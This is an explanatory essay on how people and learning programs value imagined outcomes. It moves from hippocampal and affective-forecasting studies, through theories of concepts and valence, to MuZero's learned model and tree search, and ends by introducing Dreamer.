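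People rated about 40% of the things that would meet the imagined need higher than in daily life, and about 60% of those that wouldn't meet it lower. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex followed this change in value. An imagined need can therefore affect how people rate an outcome, much as a real one does.

The people in this experiment had all been thirsty many times, so they could remember what a drink is worth to a thirsty person. That may explain why their results seem to conflict with those of the rats, which had to drink sugar water while thirsty before they would work for it. The people could also have given sensible ratings just by knowing that thirsty people want drinks. The scans can't rule this out, because the researchers looked for activity that matched those same ratings.

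### Imagining something far off

People have to weigh distant pleasures against things they can see now. In *A Critical Role for the Hippocampus in the Valuation of Imagined Outcomes*, Lebreton, Bertoux and colleagues (2013) asked people to choose between food, sports or cultural events available immediately and others available after a month, a year or ten years. Some options came with a picture, while others had only a short description, so people had to imagine them.

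In a pilot study with 15 people, those who imagined an option in more detail rated it more highly. In a scanning study with 20 people, the left hippocampus was more active when they chose a delayed option they had to imagine over an immediate one they could see. This increase didn't occur when both options had pictures or when neither did, so delay alone doesn't explain it.

People may imagine what they like in more detail, in which case the hippocampal activity would be a result of the value and not a cause. Lebreton and colleagues therefore tested patients with Alzheimer's disease, which damages the hippocampus. In the first experiment, 20 patients chose the delayed option less often when they had to imagine it than when they could see it, but this effect did not differ significantly between patients and controls (p = 0.14). The researchers then simplified the task, limiting it to food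 and shortening the delays, and tested 15 new patients and 15 healthy people. This time the difference between the groups was significant (p < 0.01).

The result suggests that people need the hippocampus to give imagined outcomes their full value. It is not conclusive, because Alzheimer's disease also damages other parts of the brain, and patients may find a written description harder to keep in mind than a picture. Lebreton and colleagues also mention a patient with hippocampal damage who struggled to imagine the future but discounted delayed money normally. The hippocampus may therefore help represent a future outcome without determining how much the delay reduces its value.

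### Choosing food with a damaged hippocampus

Damage to the hippocampus impairs imagination as well as memory. *Dark control* cites research from 2007 in which patients with such damage imagined scenes that lacked detail and spatial coherence. If people choose food by imagining eating it, these patients should also choose food poorly.

Bakkour, Palombo and colleagues (2019), in *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions*, tested six people with amnesia who had damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas, along with 14 healthy people. Everyone first rated familiar foods and then chose between pairs of them. The patients took almost twice as long to choose as the healthy people. They still tended to pick the foods they had rated more highly, but less consistently than the healthy people did. However, they were about as fast and accurate as the healthy people at judging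 whether a cloud of flickering dots was more blue or more yellow.

A larger study, *Evidence for hippocampal dependence of value-based decisions* (Enkavi, Weber and colleagues, 2017), found a similar problem. The researchers asked people to choose between pairs of candy bars and counted how often their choices went in a circle, as when someone prefers Rolo to Bounty, Bounty to Mars, and Mars to Rolo. The choices among three bars can come out in eight ways, two of them circular, so a person choosing at random would go in a circle 25% of the time.

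| Group | People | Circular choices, candy bars | Circular choices, larger of two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy with hippocampal damage | 31 | 6.07% | 0.50% |
| Epilepsy originating elsewhere | 30 | 3.37% | 1.00% |
| Healthy | 30 | 2.75% | 0.14% |

Among the 16 patients with usable brain scans, those with more hippocampal damage made more circular choices. The patients were slower than the other groups, so haste wasn't the cause. But comparing numbers is much easier than comparing candy bars, so the patients may have trouble with difficult choices in general, as Enkavi and colleagues acknowledge.

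Hippocampal damage affects choices even between familiar foods, which is surprising because a single taste was enough to weaken the hippocampal effect in the tea jelly experiment. Perhaps a remembered value is enough to tell a favourite food from a disliked one, but not to decide between two that are almost equally good. Bakkour and colleagues suggest that people settle such choices by gathering more evidence from memory, which might include imagining what each food would be like to eat. In healthy people, hippocampal activity did increase with the time they took to choose.

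None of these experiments asked patients to value a food they had never tasted. If simulation depends on the hippocampus, patients should still be able to value tea jelly by adding up how much they like tea and jelly, but they should fail to notice when two good ingredients would taste bad together.

### When people mispredict their feelings

Even a healthy person's simulation can be wrong. *Prospection* (Gilbert and Wilson, 2007) describes how people imagine an event, react to it now, and assume they will feel the same when it happens. This present reaction, called a "prefeeling", is a good guide only if the imagined event resembles the real one and the person's circumstances are similar at both times.

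The event people imagine is often unrepresentative. In an extract that Bownds (2007) posted on a blog, Gilbert and Wilson say that people who have missed trains before tend to remember their worst experience, rather than a typical one, when asked to imagine missing another. Suppose someone has missed ten trains, and nine of those experiences were worth −1 and one was worth −10. The average is −1.9, but a forecast based on the worst memory is −10. This person has scored the imagined outcome correctly, but that outcome is not typical of what is likely to happen.

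Gilbert and Wilson also propose that all animals can predict how good or bad a familiar event will be, but that humans can do this for events they have never experienced. The salt-hungry rats complicate this contrast because they approached the salt lever before salt had ever tasted good to them.

Many studies report that people overestimate how strongly, how often and for how long they will feel an emotion in response to an event, which psychologists call the *impact bias*. The tea jelly experiment found no sign of a similar bias, because people who had tasted the foods used in the imagining task valued them about as highly as people who hadn't. However, with 19 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

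*Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2013) argues that researchers have exaggerated the bias by asking an ambiguous question. Someone who has just imagined losing an election may take "How will you feel in general next week?" to mean how they will feel when they think about the loss. A week later, the researcher asks how they feel in general without mentioning the election, and they report feeling fine.

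To see how much the timing matters, Levine and colleagues gave 94 people a summary of a newspaper article about a child's death and asked how bad they would feel after reading the whole article. Three other groups read the article and rated how they felt on a nine-point scale.

| Group | People | Average rating of how bad they felt |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted from the summary | 94 | 4.92 |
| Reported immediately | 93 | 4.33 |
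| Reported after questions about the article's style and interest | 92 | 3.41 |
| Reported after a neutral two-minute video | 86 | 2.93 |

The prediction did not differ significantly from what people felt immediately, but it was far higher than what they felt two minutes later. They seem to have predicted the strength of their first reaction fairly well but not allowed for how quickly it would fade or how easily something else would distract them.

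Wilson and Gilbert reject the broader challenge in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). They argue that an earlier review by Levine's group left out contrary studies and misclassified others. Much of the disagreement concerns seven studies that asked people about their feelings towards a specific event immediately after it. Levine's group found an average bias of −0.01 standard deviations in these studies, or practically none. Wilson and Gilbert recoded four of them and got an average of 0.50, a moderate overestimate. The average depends too heavily on how researchers classify four studies to settle the question.

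Later results are mixed too. *A pilot study investigating affective forecasting biases* found that people's feelings in virtual reality were weaker than they had expected. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* describes research in which people overestimated, underestimated or accurately predicted their feelings.

A feeling's value depends on how long it lasts as well as how strong it is, so someone can predict its strength correctly and still misjudge its value. Suppose a disappointment is worth −5 on the first day and its value halves each day after that. Without discounting, the total over a week is about −9.9. Someone who predicts the first day correctly but expects the feeling to stay the same all week gets −35, about three and a half times the correct total.

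*Using emotion to guide decisions* reports that when people make important decisions, such as which college to apply to or how to rank medical training programmes, they say they rely mainly on how strong their feelings will be. It also found that people predicted the strength of their feelings more accurately than how often they would occur or how long they would last. Medical students who predicted the strength more accurately were more satisfied with their training programmes several months later. Accurate predictions may have helped them choose well, but students whose programmes turned out as expected would also tend to be both accurate and satisfied.

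## How a new thought gets a value: a shopper planning a dinner

A new option often starts as a thought, before there is anything to see or taste. Nicholas Shea's *Concepts as plug & play devices* (2022) describes a shopper at a farmers' market planning a dinner for friends. Sea bass is on special offer. The shopper imagines it with squash ("Euch"), then with fennel ("Maybe"), wonders about roasting the fennel, and completes the meal with chickpeas and sourdough bread. The shopper may never have eaten these foods together, so the reactions can't simply be memories of the dishes.

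### From ingredients to a scene

In Shea's account, the shopper begins by combining concepts. A concept is a reusable part of thought, such as SEA BASS or SQUASH, and people can combine almost any concept with any other. For example, they can think about soldiers riding polar bears as easily as about soldiers riding horses.

Each concept then calls up what the shopper knows about its subject. For squash, this might include its colour and sweetness, how it softens in the oven and how much the shopper has enjoyed it before. Different specialised systems in the brain hold this knowledge, some dealing with taste and others with movement or the layout of the market.

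Next, the shopper has to fit these pieces together into one scene. APPLE brings to mind something different in APPLE TREE than in APPLE CRUMBLE, and a shopper imagining squash beside a fish is more likely to picture roasted slices than a whole squash on a stall. Finally, the shopper reacts to the scene much as they would to the dish on the table. They can then change one part, for example by frying the fennel or replacing the chickpeas with lentils, and see whether their reaction changes. They also react to the plan, since the bread stall may be too far to walk back to.

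The shopper is predicting and scoring outcomes, as the antelope did at the pond, but with an internal model spread over several systems. Imagining the scene combines the knowledge in those systems, which is how a person can learn something new from a thought alone. Shea cites experiments in which people had to say when water would spill from a tipped glass. Those who reasoned about it usually got it wrong, while those who imagined tipping the glass could get it right. People's systems for controlling movement evidently held knowledge they couldn't put into words. The experiments don't show, though, that people are equally good at imagining how fish tastes with squash.

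### Concepts that connect at both ends

Shea's model for this is the place cell in a rat's hippocampus. As the rat explores, cells for neighbouring places become linked, and its brain can later run through those links to plan a route. Shea calls such a cell a "plug & play device" because the brain can disconnect it from the world, use it in a simulation and then reconnect it.

A place cell belongs to one specialised system, and a map of places can't represent the smell of fennel. A concept links many such systems to the structure of a thought. Shea compares a concept to a hook with odd-shaped objects hanging from it. The hooks are easy to hang side by side in any order, but it is much harder to make the objects form a coherent picture.

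Reusable parts also make it easier to change values. *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making* (Shea, Krug and Tobler, 2008) describes a restaurant where customers order by number. "142" means Sichuan beef with rice and "147" means beef in oyster sauce with noodles, but neither number has a part that stands for beef. If the menu has 20 beef dishes, a diner who stores one value for each number and then stops liking beef has to correct 20 values. A diner who thinks of the dishes as combinations that include BEEF has to correct only one, and the change also applies to beef dishes the diner has never ordered.

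### Dog bites man

DOG BITES MAN and MAN BITES DOG combine the same three concepts in different ways, so they should produce different scenes and usually different values. Shea accepts that his account has to explain this, but he offers only a tentative answer.

Computer models can already record who does what. In one common method, the program combines a code for "dog" with a code for "the one who acts" so that it can recover both later. This keeps DOG the same in every thought, but it doesn't explain why the imagined dog should look different when it is biting than when a man is biting it. Shea describes a 2015 brain-scan study that found separate areas in the left temporal lobe for who acts and who is acted upon, but the study also doesn't explain how the brain uses this information to imagine a suitable dog.

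Shea suggests that the brain represents dogs in a space with many dimensions, such as size and colour. BIG DOG picks out the part of the space where dogs are large. If one dimension runs from acting to being acted upon, DOG BITES MAN picks out dogs that are acting, perhaps with bared teeth, and MAN BITES DOG picks out dogs that are being acted upon. The brain then has to combine the chosen dog with a suitable man and a suitable bite to form the scene.

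This might work for short thoughts, but longer ones are harder. In "the dog that the man kicked bites him", the same dog is acted upon and then acts, so a single position on that dimension can't describe it. Shea calls the proposal a sketch and says the problem needs more research.

### A score without a scene

The shopper may be able to value a dinner idea without imagining a scene. In *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*, Steven Byrnes proposes that the brain learns a function that gives any thought a score, which he calls valence, based on the concepts active in it. According to *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, a thought with positive valence stays in mind and, if it is a plan for immediate action, the person will probably carry it out. The brain drops a thought with negative valence and comes up with another, partly at random. Byrnes compares this to a bacterium that keeps swimming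 while things are going well and otherwise tumbles in a random new direction.

As a simple model, Byrnes treats the valence of a thought as a weighted average of the valences of its parts:

V(thought) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Each v is the learned valence of one part of the thought, and each w is the share of attention that part gets. Suppose the shopper gives sea bass a valence of 4 and squash a valence of 2. With equal attention to both, "sea bass with squash" gets 3, which is too high for "Euch". But the thought may have other parts, such as SWEET THING WITH FISH. If the shopper has learned from other meals to give that part a valence of −12, and all three parts get equal attention, the average is (4 + 2 − 12) / 3 = −2, so the shopper rejects the new dish without imagining its taste.

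The learned valences ultimately come from innate drives, such as those that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. (Byrnes gives such drives a similar role in explaining the salt-hungry rats.) When no innate drive is responding to a thought, the brain uses a learned guess based on the valence of similar past thoughts and of whatever tended to follow them. This is similar to the model-free update rule, but it applies to thoughts as well as situations.

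Byrnes allows that people imagine outcomes. Someone who goes upstairs for a sweater is thinking "I'm getting a sweater", and the expected warmth is part of that thought. But the same function can also score a thought that contains no imagined scene.

### Mixed feelings and guilt by association

If the brain scores thoughts in this way, a person should be able to judge an unfamiliar plan almost at once, and the judgement should depend on how they think about it. Byrnes gives the example of going to the gym. Let keeping a New Year's resolution have a valence of 4 and a loud, cold room a valence of −6. Someone who gives 80% of their attention to the resolution gets

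0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−6) = 2

and goes. If they give 80% to the room instead, they get

0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × (−6) = −4

and stay at home. They have predicted the same visit both times. On this view, "mixed feelings" about the gym are different valences for different thoughts about it, and the visit itself has no single valence.

The account also predicts guilt by association, in which a thought takes on some of the valence of another thought it often leads to. Suppose fennel starts at 0 but keeps reminding the shopper of a disliked neighbour who grows it and whose valence is −5. With a step size of 0.1 and no discounting over such a short delay, fennel falls to −0.5 after one reminder and about −3.3 after ten, even though the shopper has learned nothing bad about how it tastes.

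Byrnes uses this to explain arguments about whether to be for or against something as broad as capitalism or religion. Liking "capitalism" is a rule of thumb that makes a plan seem better the more it resembles capitalism, rather than a judgement about any particular policy. Byrnes and a friend tend to agree about specific economic policies, although one likes the word and the other dislikes it, because they also disagree about what counts as capitalism, which largely cancels out the difference.

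These examples fit direct scoring well, but they don't rule out simulation. A shopper who thinks of the neighbour may imagine a less pleasant dinner, and someone who focuses on the cold room may imagine a different visit. The strongest evidence for direct scoring would be a dislike that persists even when the person agrees the outcome would be just as good.

### Fighting against something

Negated thoughts are a problem for a simple average. The more someone hates a group, the more appealing they find the thought "I will fight against them", but averaging would make it less appealing because the thought contains the concept of the group, which has a strongly negative valence. "X is about to end" and "X is false" cause the same problem.

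The test with four ingredients, such as strawberry and pesto, also works for thoughts. Suppose someone gives these values to four of them:

| | Friend | Enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Help | 5 | −3 |
| Harm | −5 | 3 |

The values of helping a friend and harming an enemy add up to 8, and the values of harming a friend and helping an enemy add up to −8. If the value of a thought were the sum of the values of its concepts, the two totals would be equal, because both pairs of thoughts contain the same four concepts.

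One of Byrnes's replies is that the person has a separate concept, the group as a target of righteous anger, with its own positive valence. The objection is that this kind of reply can explain anything, because a defender can add a corrective concept whenever the sum gives the wrong answer. Extra concepts also take away the method's main advantage. With 50 actions and 100 people, a brain that scores each concept separately has to learn only 150 values to score all 5,000 combinations. If every combination needs its own value, the brain has to learn 5,000, and it can't score a new combination until it has learned that combination's value.

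In June 2026, Byrnes rewrote this part of the account. He now says only the learned guess is roughly a sum, and that innate drives can override it. For instance, a social drive might respond directly to the thought of an enemy's defeat. For "I'm going to avoid traffic", he suggests people mostly imagine driving along clear roads, which are good in themselves. He says he is not sure of the details.

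Both replies bring the account closer to Shea's. To imagine clear roads, the brain has to turn a negated thought into the scene that would make it true. A drive can respond to an enemy's defeat only if the brain represents who has defeated whom, which is the same problem as DOG BITES MAN. Byrnes's claim is still plausible in a weaker form, where the sum gives a quick first guess that is good enough for many thoughts. If so, the guess should be least reliable for thoughts whose meaning depends on "not", "against" or who does what to whom.

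### Somatic markers

According to a 1994 proposal by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, the shopper's score for a scene or a set of concepts would be a *somatic marker*, an emotional signal based on the state of the body. *Internal Simulation of Behavior Has an Adaptive Advantage* (Broekens, 2005) describes two ways the brain could produce this signal. In the body loop, the prefrontal cortex changes the state of the body, for example by tightening the stomach, and the somatosensory cortex, which represents the body, registers the change. In the "as if" loop, the prefrontal cortex acts on the somatosensory cortex directly, so the brain represents a tight stomach even though the stomach hasn't tightened. Through learning, markers become attached to imagined outcomes and influence the choice between them.

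Broekens tested a simplified version in a program where a simulated agent looked for food on a grid. Food was worth 1 and lava −1. After every real step, the agent could simulate one further step and use the marker of the predicted situation to adjust its choice. A marker combined the situation's reward with the markers of the situations the agent expected to follow, much like the values in the Bellman equation. The agent learned significantly better with simulation than without it. It judged imagined outcomes using the markers it had learned from real events, so it needed no separate module to do this.

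However, the agent had no body, so the experiment supports the use of learned scores in simulation but not the idea that those scores are bodily. The "as if" loop also makes that idea harder to test. If the shopper's stomach tightens at the thought of squash with sea bass, the body loop explains it, and if the body doesn't react, the "as if" loop can explain that. A useful test would have to disrupt the brain's representation of the body and measure whether people's choices get worse.

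Byrnes also distinguishes having a feeling from imagining having it. A person who says "I would be so incredibly angry" may have a slightly faster heartbeat, but not nearly as fast as a furious person's. Similarly, the shopper can predict that a dish would disgust a guest while finding the thought of it only mildly unpleasant. The shopper's own reaction is the score for the predicted outcome, which includes the guest's disgust.

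### A measure of value or a command

Philosophers usually use "valence" for how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, as Barlassina does in *Valence*. But for Byrnes, the thought of climbing the stairs for a sweater has positive valence because it motivates the person to go, even though the climb isn't pleasant. According to *Is valence a unitary and amodal natural kind?* (2026), philosophers disagree about whether valence depends on what a mental state represents, on an attitude towards it, or on the state's role in the mind.

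*On Valence* (Carruthers, 2023) compares two theories of what valence is. According to *evaluativism*, which Carruthers defends, valence represents how good or bad something is for the organism, much as our rough sense of number represents how many things there are without our counting them. According to *imperativism*, valence is a command about the experience it belongs to, either "more of this!" or "less of this!". When the shopper thinks "Euch", evaluativism holds that the feeling represents the dish as bad, while imperativism holds that the feeling is a command to stop having that experience.

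Carruthers's main argument starts from how animals learn and choose. When an apple tastes better than expected, the brain raises its stored value for apples. When a person imagines two options, they usually choose the one with the better valence. Carruthers argues that valence plays this role because it carries information about what is good or bad for the animal, so it must at least represent value. Valence may also include commands, but they aren't needed to explain its role.

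If valence were a command to do something, it should involve brain areas that plan actions or keep track of active goals. But the activity that tracks valence appears mainly elsewhere, for example in the orbitofrontal cortex and the ventral striatum. And if a horrible accident produced the command "less of this!", people should look away, yet many can't help staring. Evaluativism explains the staring more easily, because it is useful to know about bad things.

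Neither argument is decisive. A command to keep or drop a thought, like Byrnes's valence signal, might not need the areas that plan movements. An imperativist could also adopt Byrnes's suggestion that very unpleasant thoughts persist because a separate mechanism holds attention on them. The person would then get the command to look away but fail to obey it.

Martínez and Barlassina (2026) reply to the main argument in *The informational profile of valence*. They accept that the information a signal carries helps settle what it means, but argue that valence carries much more information about behaviour than about the world. It also comes later in the brain's processing, closer to where behaviour is produced than to the senses. For example, an unpleasant feeling might come from cold, hunger, an insult or bad fish, so if we know only that someone feels bad, we can infer little about what has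 happened. We can infer more about what they will do, which is try to make the feeling stop. Carruthers could reply that cold, hunger, insults and bad fish are all bad for the person, and that valence carries information about this shared property. The dispute then depends on whether "bad for the person" counts as a fact about the world that the brain could detect.

The shopper's aim depends on what valence is. Carruthers points out that if valence is a command about experiences, and all decisions depend on valence, then people always act to get certain experiences for themselves. The shopper would then be cooking to have a pleasant experience. If valence instead represents value, the shopper can be cooking because it would be good for the friends to enjoy their dinner.

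Carruthers also says that largely separate brain networks process positive and negative valence, although people can compare the two. If so, the single number in Byrnes's formula must come from a later stage that combines them. Choosing between evaluativism and imperativism doesn't settle whether the brain needs a scene to produce valence, since a score produced without one could equally be a measure or a command.

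### Meat or dairy?

The shopper can score only the options that come to mind. Sara Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that the way a person divides up the possibilities is part of what they value. Her example is Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and later became an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy. But when she plans lunch, she still asks "Should I have meat or dairy?", which can lead to a different meal than asking "Should I have something spicy?" In Aronowitz's view, Masha still partly values her old way of life.

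Another of her characters, Hamza, wants to protect birds and is buying windows. He chooses between single and double panes, although a visible coating matters far more. The numbers in this table are invented and show how safe each window is for birds:

| | Visible coating | No visible coating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pane | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Double pane | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Average | 9.5 | 1.5 | |

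Hamza chooses double panes and leaves the coating to chance, so he can expect a score of 6. With the same concern for birds and knowledge of windows, he could have expected 9.5 if he had asked about the coating and left the panes to chance. An ideal planner would pick the division whose resulting plan scores highest after subtracting the effort of using that division. Hamza should therefore ask about the coating unless the extra thought takes more than 3.5 points' worth of effort.

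In such a planner, the division would only reflect what the planner already values. Aronowitz argues that people's divisions have other sources too. She cites a study in which French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers tend to use a new verb when a moving person changes direction, while German speakers often keep the same one. The French speakers in the study were more likely to mark a new event at these changes. People also keep old divisions in memory, perhaps because revising them each time their values changed would take too much effort.

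This evidence shows that a person's present values don't fully determine how they divide up the world, but not that the divisions are values. French speakers presumably don't care more about changes of direction, and Hamza seems to care about birds but to think badly about windows. Aronowitz prefers to call Hamza ambivalent, because she thinks a person may do well to change their values to fit their divisions. Zaid, for example, doesn't care about birds but picks up his brother's habit of noticing what affects them. Aronowitz says this gives Zaid some reason to start caring, though she isn't sure readers will find this intuitive. She also knows of no study that has tested whether people's former values survive as Masha's do.

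Whether or not these divisions count as values, they affect the choice before the shopper scores any options. A shopper who asks "Which fish?" won't imagine a mushroom pie, however good it would have been.

### Changing values by thinking

An innate drive like hunger will influence someone nearly every day whatever they believe, but people can also revise what they value by reflecting on it. A philosopher may change her mind about ethics and then act differently. A believer who comes to find the idea of a god inconsistent with everything else he knows may stop valuing prayer. A shopper writing a list does something similar on a small scale, deciding at home what is worth buying and acting on that decision later.

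Byrnes agrees that reflection changes values but holds that it always draws on innate drives. Nobody will care if someone says that trousers should have an even number of belt loops and the only reason given is that an odd number would be bad. "The oppressed will get justice" does move people, because justice already has a positive valence for them, which Byrnes traces to social drives such as compassion. For Byrnes, a drive is an innate mechanism that produces a signal in certain situations, while a goal such as getting out of debt consists of learned concepts.

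The two claims are compatible if "beyond" means that the drives don't determine where reflection will lead. Suppose the shopper starts to wonder whether fish suffer and gives up sea bass. The shopper is as hungry as before, and the concern for fish may have grown out of an innate compassion for other people. But hunger and compassion alone didn't determine that result. Another shopper with the same drives might have thought about the family's fishing business instead. Byrnes likewise expects the outcome to depend on the order of a person's thoughts, their culture and the strength of each drive.

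A person can also value or dislike their own desires. Byrnes describes a smoker who wants a cigarette but dislikes the urge because it gets in the way of quitting. The thought of the taste of smoke has positive valence, while the thought of being someone who gives in has negative valence. Which thought prevails depends partly on what the smoker pays attention to. Carruthers gives a similar explanation for a saint who feels proud when a crowd applauds, then is mortified at being proud because the saint is now judging the pride itself.

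Reflection can change how a thing feels. Carruthers cites evidence that a wine tastes better to people who expect it to be good. Similarly, learning where the fish came from may make the imagined dish less appetising, so the shopper doesn't have to reject it while wanting it just as much.

### Telling simulation from direct scoring

The brain probably uses both methods. If the market sells 30 ingredients, the shopper could combine them in 435 pairs or 4,060 groups of three. At three seconds each, imagining all the pairs would take about 22 minutes, and imagining all the groups of three would take more than three hours. The shopper could use a quick score to choose the few dishes worth imagining. The question is then which method produces a particular judgement.

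One test would use thoughts that contain the same concepts but differ in value, such as "my friend beats my rival" and "my rival beats my friend". People would rate each thought either almost instantly or after a few seconds. If the first reaction is a sum over concepts, the two thoughts should get similar quick ratings but different slow ones. If the quick ratings also differ, the simplest form of direct scoring is wrong, but the brain might still have learned separate scores for "friend wins" and "rival wins".

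A revaluation test would be more informative. Experimenters could give people pleasant ingredients from blue and red jars and let them discover, from a few examples, that any blue ingredient turns bitter when mixed with any red one. People would then rate blue and red pairs they had never tasted. Low ratings alone would not show that people were predicting bitterness, because they might just have learned that "blue with red" is bad. The experimenters would then change the value of bitterness, for instance by paying people for each bitter mixture they choose. People who predict bitterness should immediately choose the untasted pairs more often, while people who rely on a stored dislike of "blue with red" should keep avoiding them until they learn a new score.

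This would show that people predict an outcome, but not that they simulate its taste, since they could think "that will be bitter" in words. To test for simulation, the experimenters could ask people to rate new pairs while holding something strongly flavoured in their mouths, which should make other tastes harder to imagine. If these people could still say which mixtures would be bitter, but became worse at judging how unpleasant each would be, the imagined taste was probably contributing to the score.

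## Programs that learn a model and plan with it: MuZero and Dreamer

Engineers who build a program know whether it predicts outcomes and can switch off the prediction to see what changes, whereas psychologists have to infer from ratings and scans whether a shopper imagines a dish before judging it. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) and Dreamer, a series of programs by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, both learn their internal models from experience. MuZero plans at the moment of choice, while Dreamer plans in advance by practising on imagined rollouts and then acts without looking ahead.

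### Three learned functions

MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, used the rules of Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) to work out where each move would lead. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules with three functions that a neural network learns:

- The representation function turns recent observations, such as the last eight positions in a game of Go, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
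- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and estimates its value and the probability that each move is the one to play.

The rewards come from the game. In board games a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, while in Atari video games the reward is the points scored.

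To train the network, MuZero starts from a position in a game it has played and runs the dynamics function through the next five moves. It then adjusts the network to bring the predicted rewards closer to the real ones, the predicted values closer to what followed, and the predicted moves closer to those its search favoured.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the model only has to predict what matters for planning, namely rewards, values and good moves. Its hidden state doesn't have to resemble the board or the screen. In a racing game, for example, it can leave out the clouds.

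This saves effort, but it could make MuZero bad at a revaluation test. If the designers started awarding points for driving under a cloud, the program might have no representation of clouds to link to the new reward, and would have to learn one first. A rat that has just come to dislike a food already knows which food the lever brings.

### One search, step by step

MuZero plans with Monte Carlo tree search, running 800 simulations before each move in board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation follows a path through the tree of moves already explored and adds one new hidden state, called a leaf, at the end. The prediction function estimates the leaf's value, so the program doesn't have to simulate the rest of the game.

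Suppose a program with a discount factor of 0.9 is playing a one-player game and has two possible moves, A and B. It looks once at each and then looks further down A:

| Simulation | What it finds | Result for the first move | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reward 0, leaf worth 0.8 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.72 | none yet |
| B | Reward 0.3, leaf worth 0.2 | 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
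| A, then another move | No reward, leaf worth 0.1 | 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.081 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

After each simulation, the program passes the result back up the path. At every step it adds the reward and discounts what comes after, then updates a running average for the move it took there:

new Q = (N × Q + G) / (N + 1)

Q is the move's average so far, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and G is the new result. For A this gives (1 × 0.72 + 0.081) / 2 = 0.40. The first estimate for A was too high, and after looking one step further, the search now rates B higher.

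The program also needs a rule for choosing which branch to explore next. If it always followed the highest average, it might never return to a good move that looked bad at first. MuZero therefore adds a bonus to each average and explores the move with the highest total:

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √(total visits) / (1 + N(a))

P(a) is the probability that the prediction function gave to move a, known as the policy prior, and c is about 1.25. The bonus is larger for moves that the network favours and shrinks as the search visits them. (MuZero also rescales the averages to lie between 0 and 1, which this example leaves out.)

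If the prior is 0.5 for each move, the totals after the first two simulations are 0.72 + 0.44 = 1.16 for A and 0.48 + 0.44 = 0.92 for B, so the program tries A again. After the third simulation, the totals are 0.40 + 0.36 = 0.76 for A and 0.48 + 0.54 = 1.02 for B, so it tries B next. If the prior were instead 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, the totals after the third simulation would be 1.05 and 0.59, and the program would keep exploring A even though A's value had fallen from 0.72 to 0.40.

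The Bellman equation uses the best available action at each step, while MuZero averages over everything it has tried. The difference shrinks as the search continues, because MuZero returns more often to the better moves. For example, if it searches A again and finds a different second move leading to a leaf worth 0.8, the result is 0.65 and A's average recovers to 0.48.

After its simulations, MuZero chooses a move based on how often it visited each one. It uses visits rather than average value because a single overestimated leaf can inflate an average, while a move collects many visits only if its estimated value stays high as the search continues. If there are only two moves and one has three times as many visits, MuZero plays that move about 75% of the time early in Atari training and 99% of the time near the end.

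### Results in Go and Atari

In 2019, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and did slightly better in Go, without being given the rules. In the 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's. The best earlier program, the model-free R2D2, had reached 1,921%, and MuZero beat it in 42 of the games.

Searching ahead helped MuZero much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, it kept improving as its search time increased to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. In Atari, its scores stopped rising at around 100 simulations per move, and it played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to picking the move to which the network already gives the highest probability. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari model was less accurate, and that by the end of training the network had learned to choose good moves without searching.

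Search still mattered while the program was learning. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, a version trained with model-free updates and no search improved more slowly and ended with a much lower score. A program can rely on prediction to learn and still do fairly well without it afterward.

MuZero has had several successors. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes Stochastic MuZero, which can handle chance and so play backgammon, and Sampled MuZero, which can choose from very large sets of actions. MuZero Unplugged learns from recorded games. EfficientZero adds a training signal that makes the predicted hidden state match the one produced by the next real observation.

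### Accurate mainly about its own moves

A program that improves by searching has to judge moves it doesn't usually make. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how well MuZero does this. The researchers trained 30 copies on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout.

They first compared the rewards the model predicted with those MuZero received when it chose its own actions. The errors were close to zero over one or two steps but grew with the length of the rollout. They then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its rewards. This makes sense because the model learns from games MuZero plays, where such sequences are rarer.

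It also limits how much the program can gain from planning. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were very inaccurate at predicting how well the same program's later, better play would do. A longer search won't find a good way of playing if the model doesn't predict that it will do well.

The policy prior reduces the problem by steering the search towards familiar moves. When He and colleagues gave every move the same prior, search with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the normal prior, planning improved on the network's first choice in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though much less than with a perfect model. In Breakout it brought no improvement.

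These tests were harder for the model than normal play, because He and colleagues replaced the stored values at the leaves with long random rollouts. The tests also covered only three fairly simple games, and the results in Go show that a learned model can support a much longer search. He and colleagues suspect that MuZero succeeds partly because learning a model helps its network better represent values and moves, rather than because the model is good at finding new plans.

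### Practice on imagined rollouts

Dreamer uses its model differently from MuZero. The third version, DreamerV3, has three parts: a world model that predicts what will follow from an action, a critic that stores values, and an actor that holds the policy (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*).

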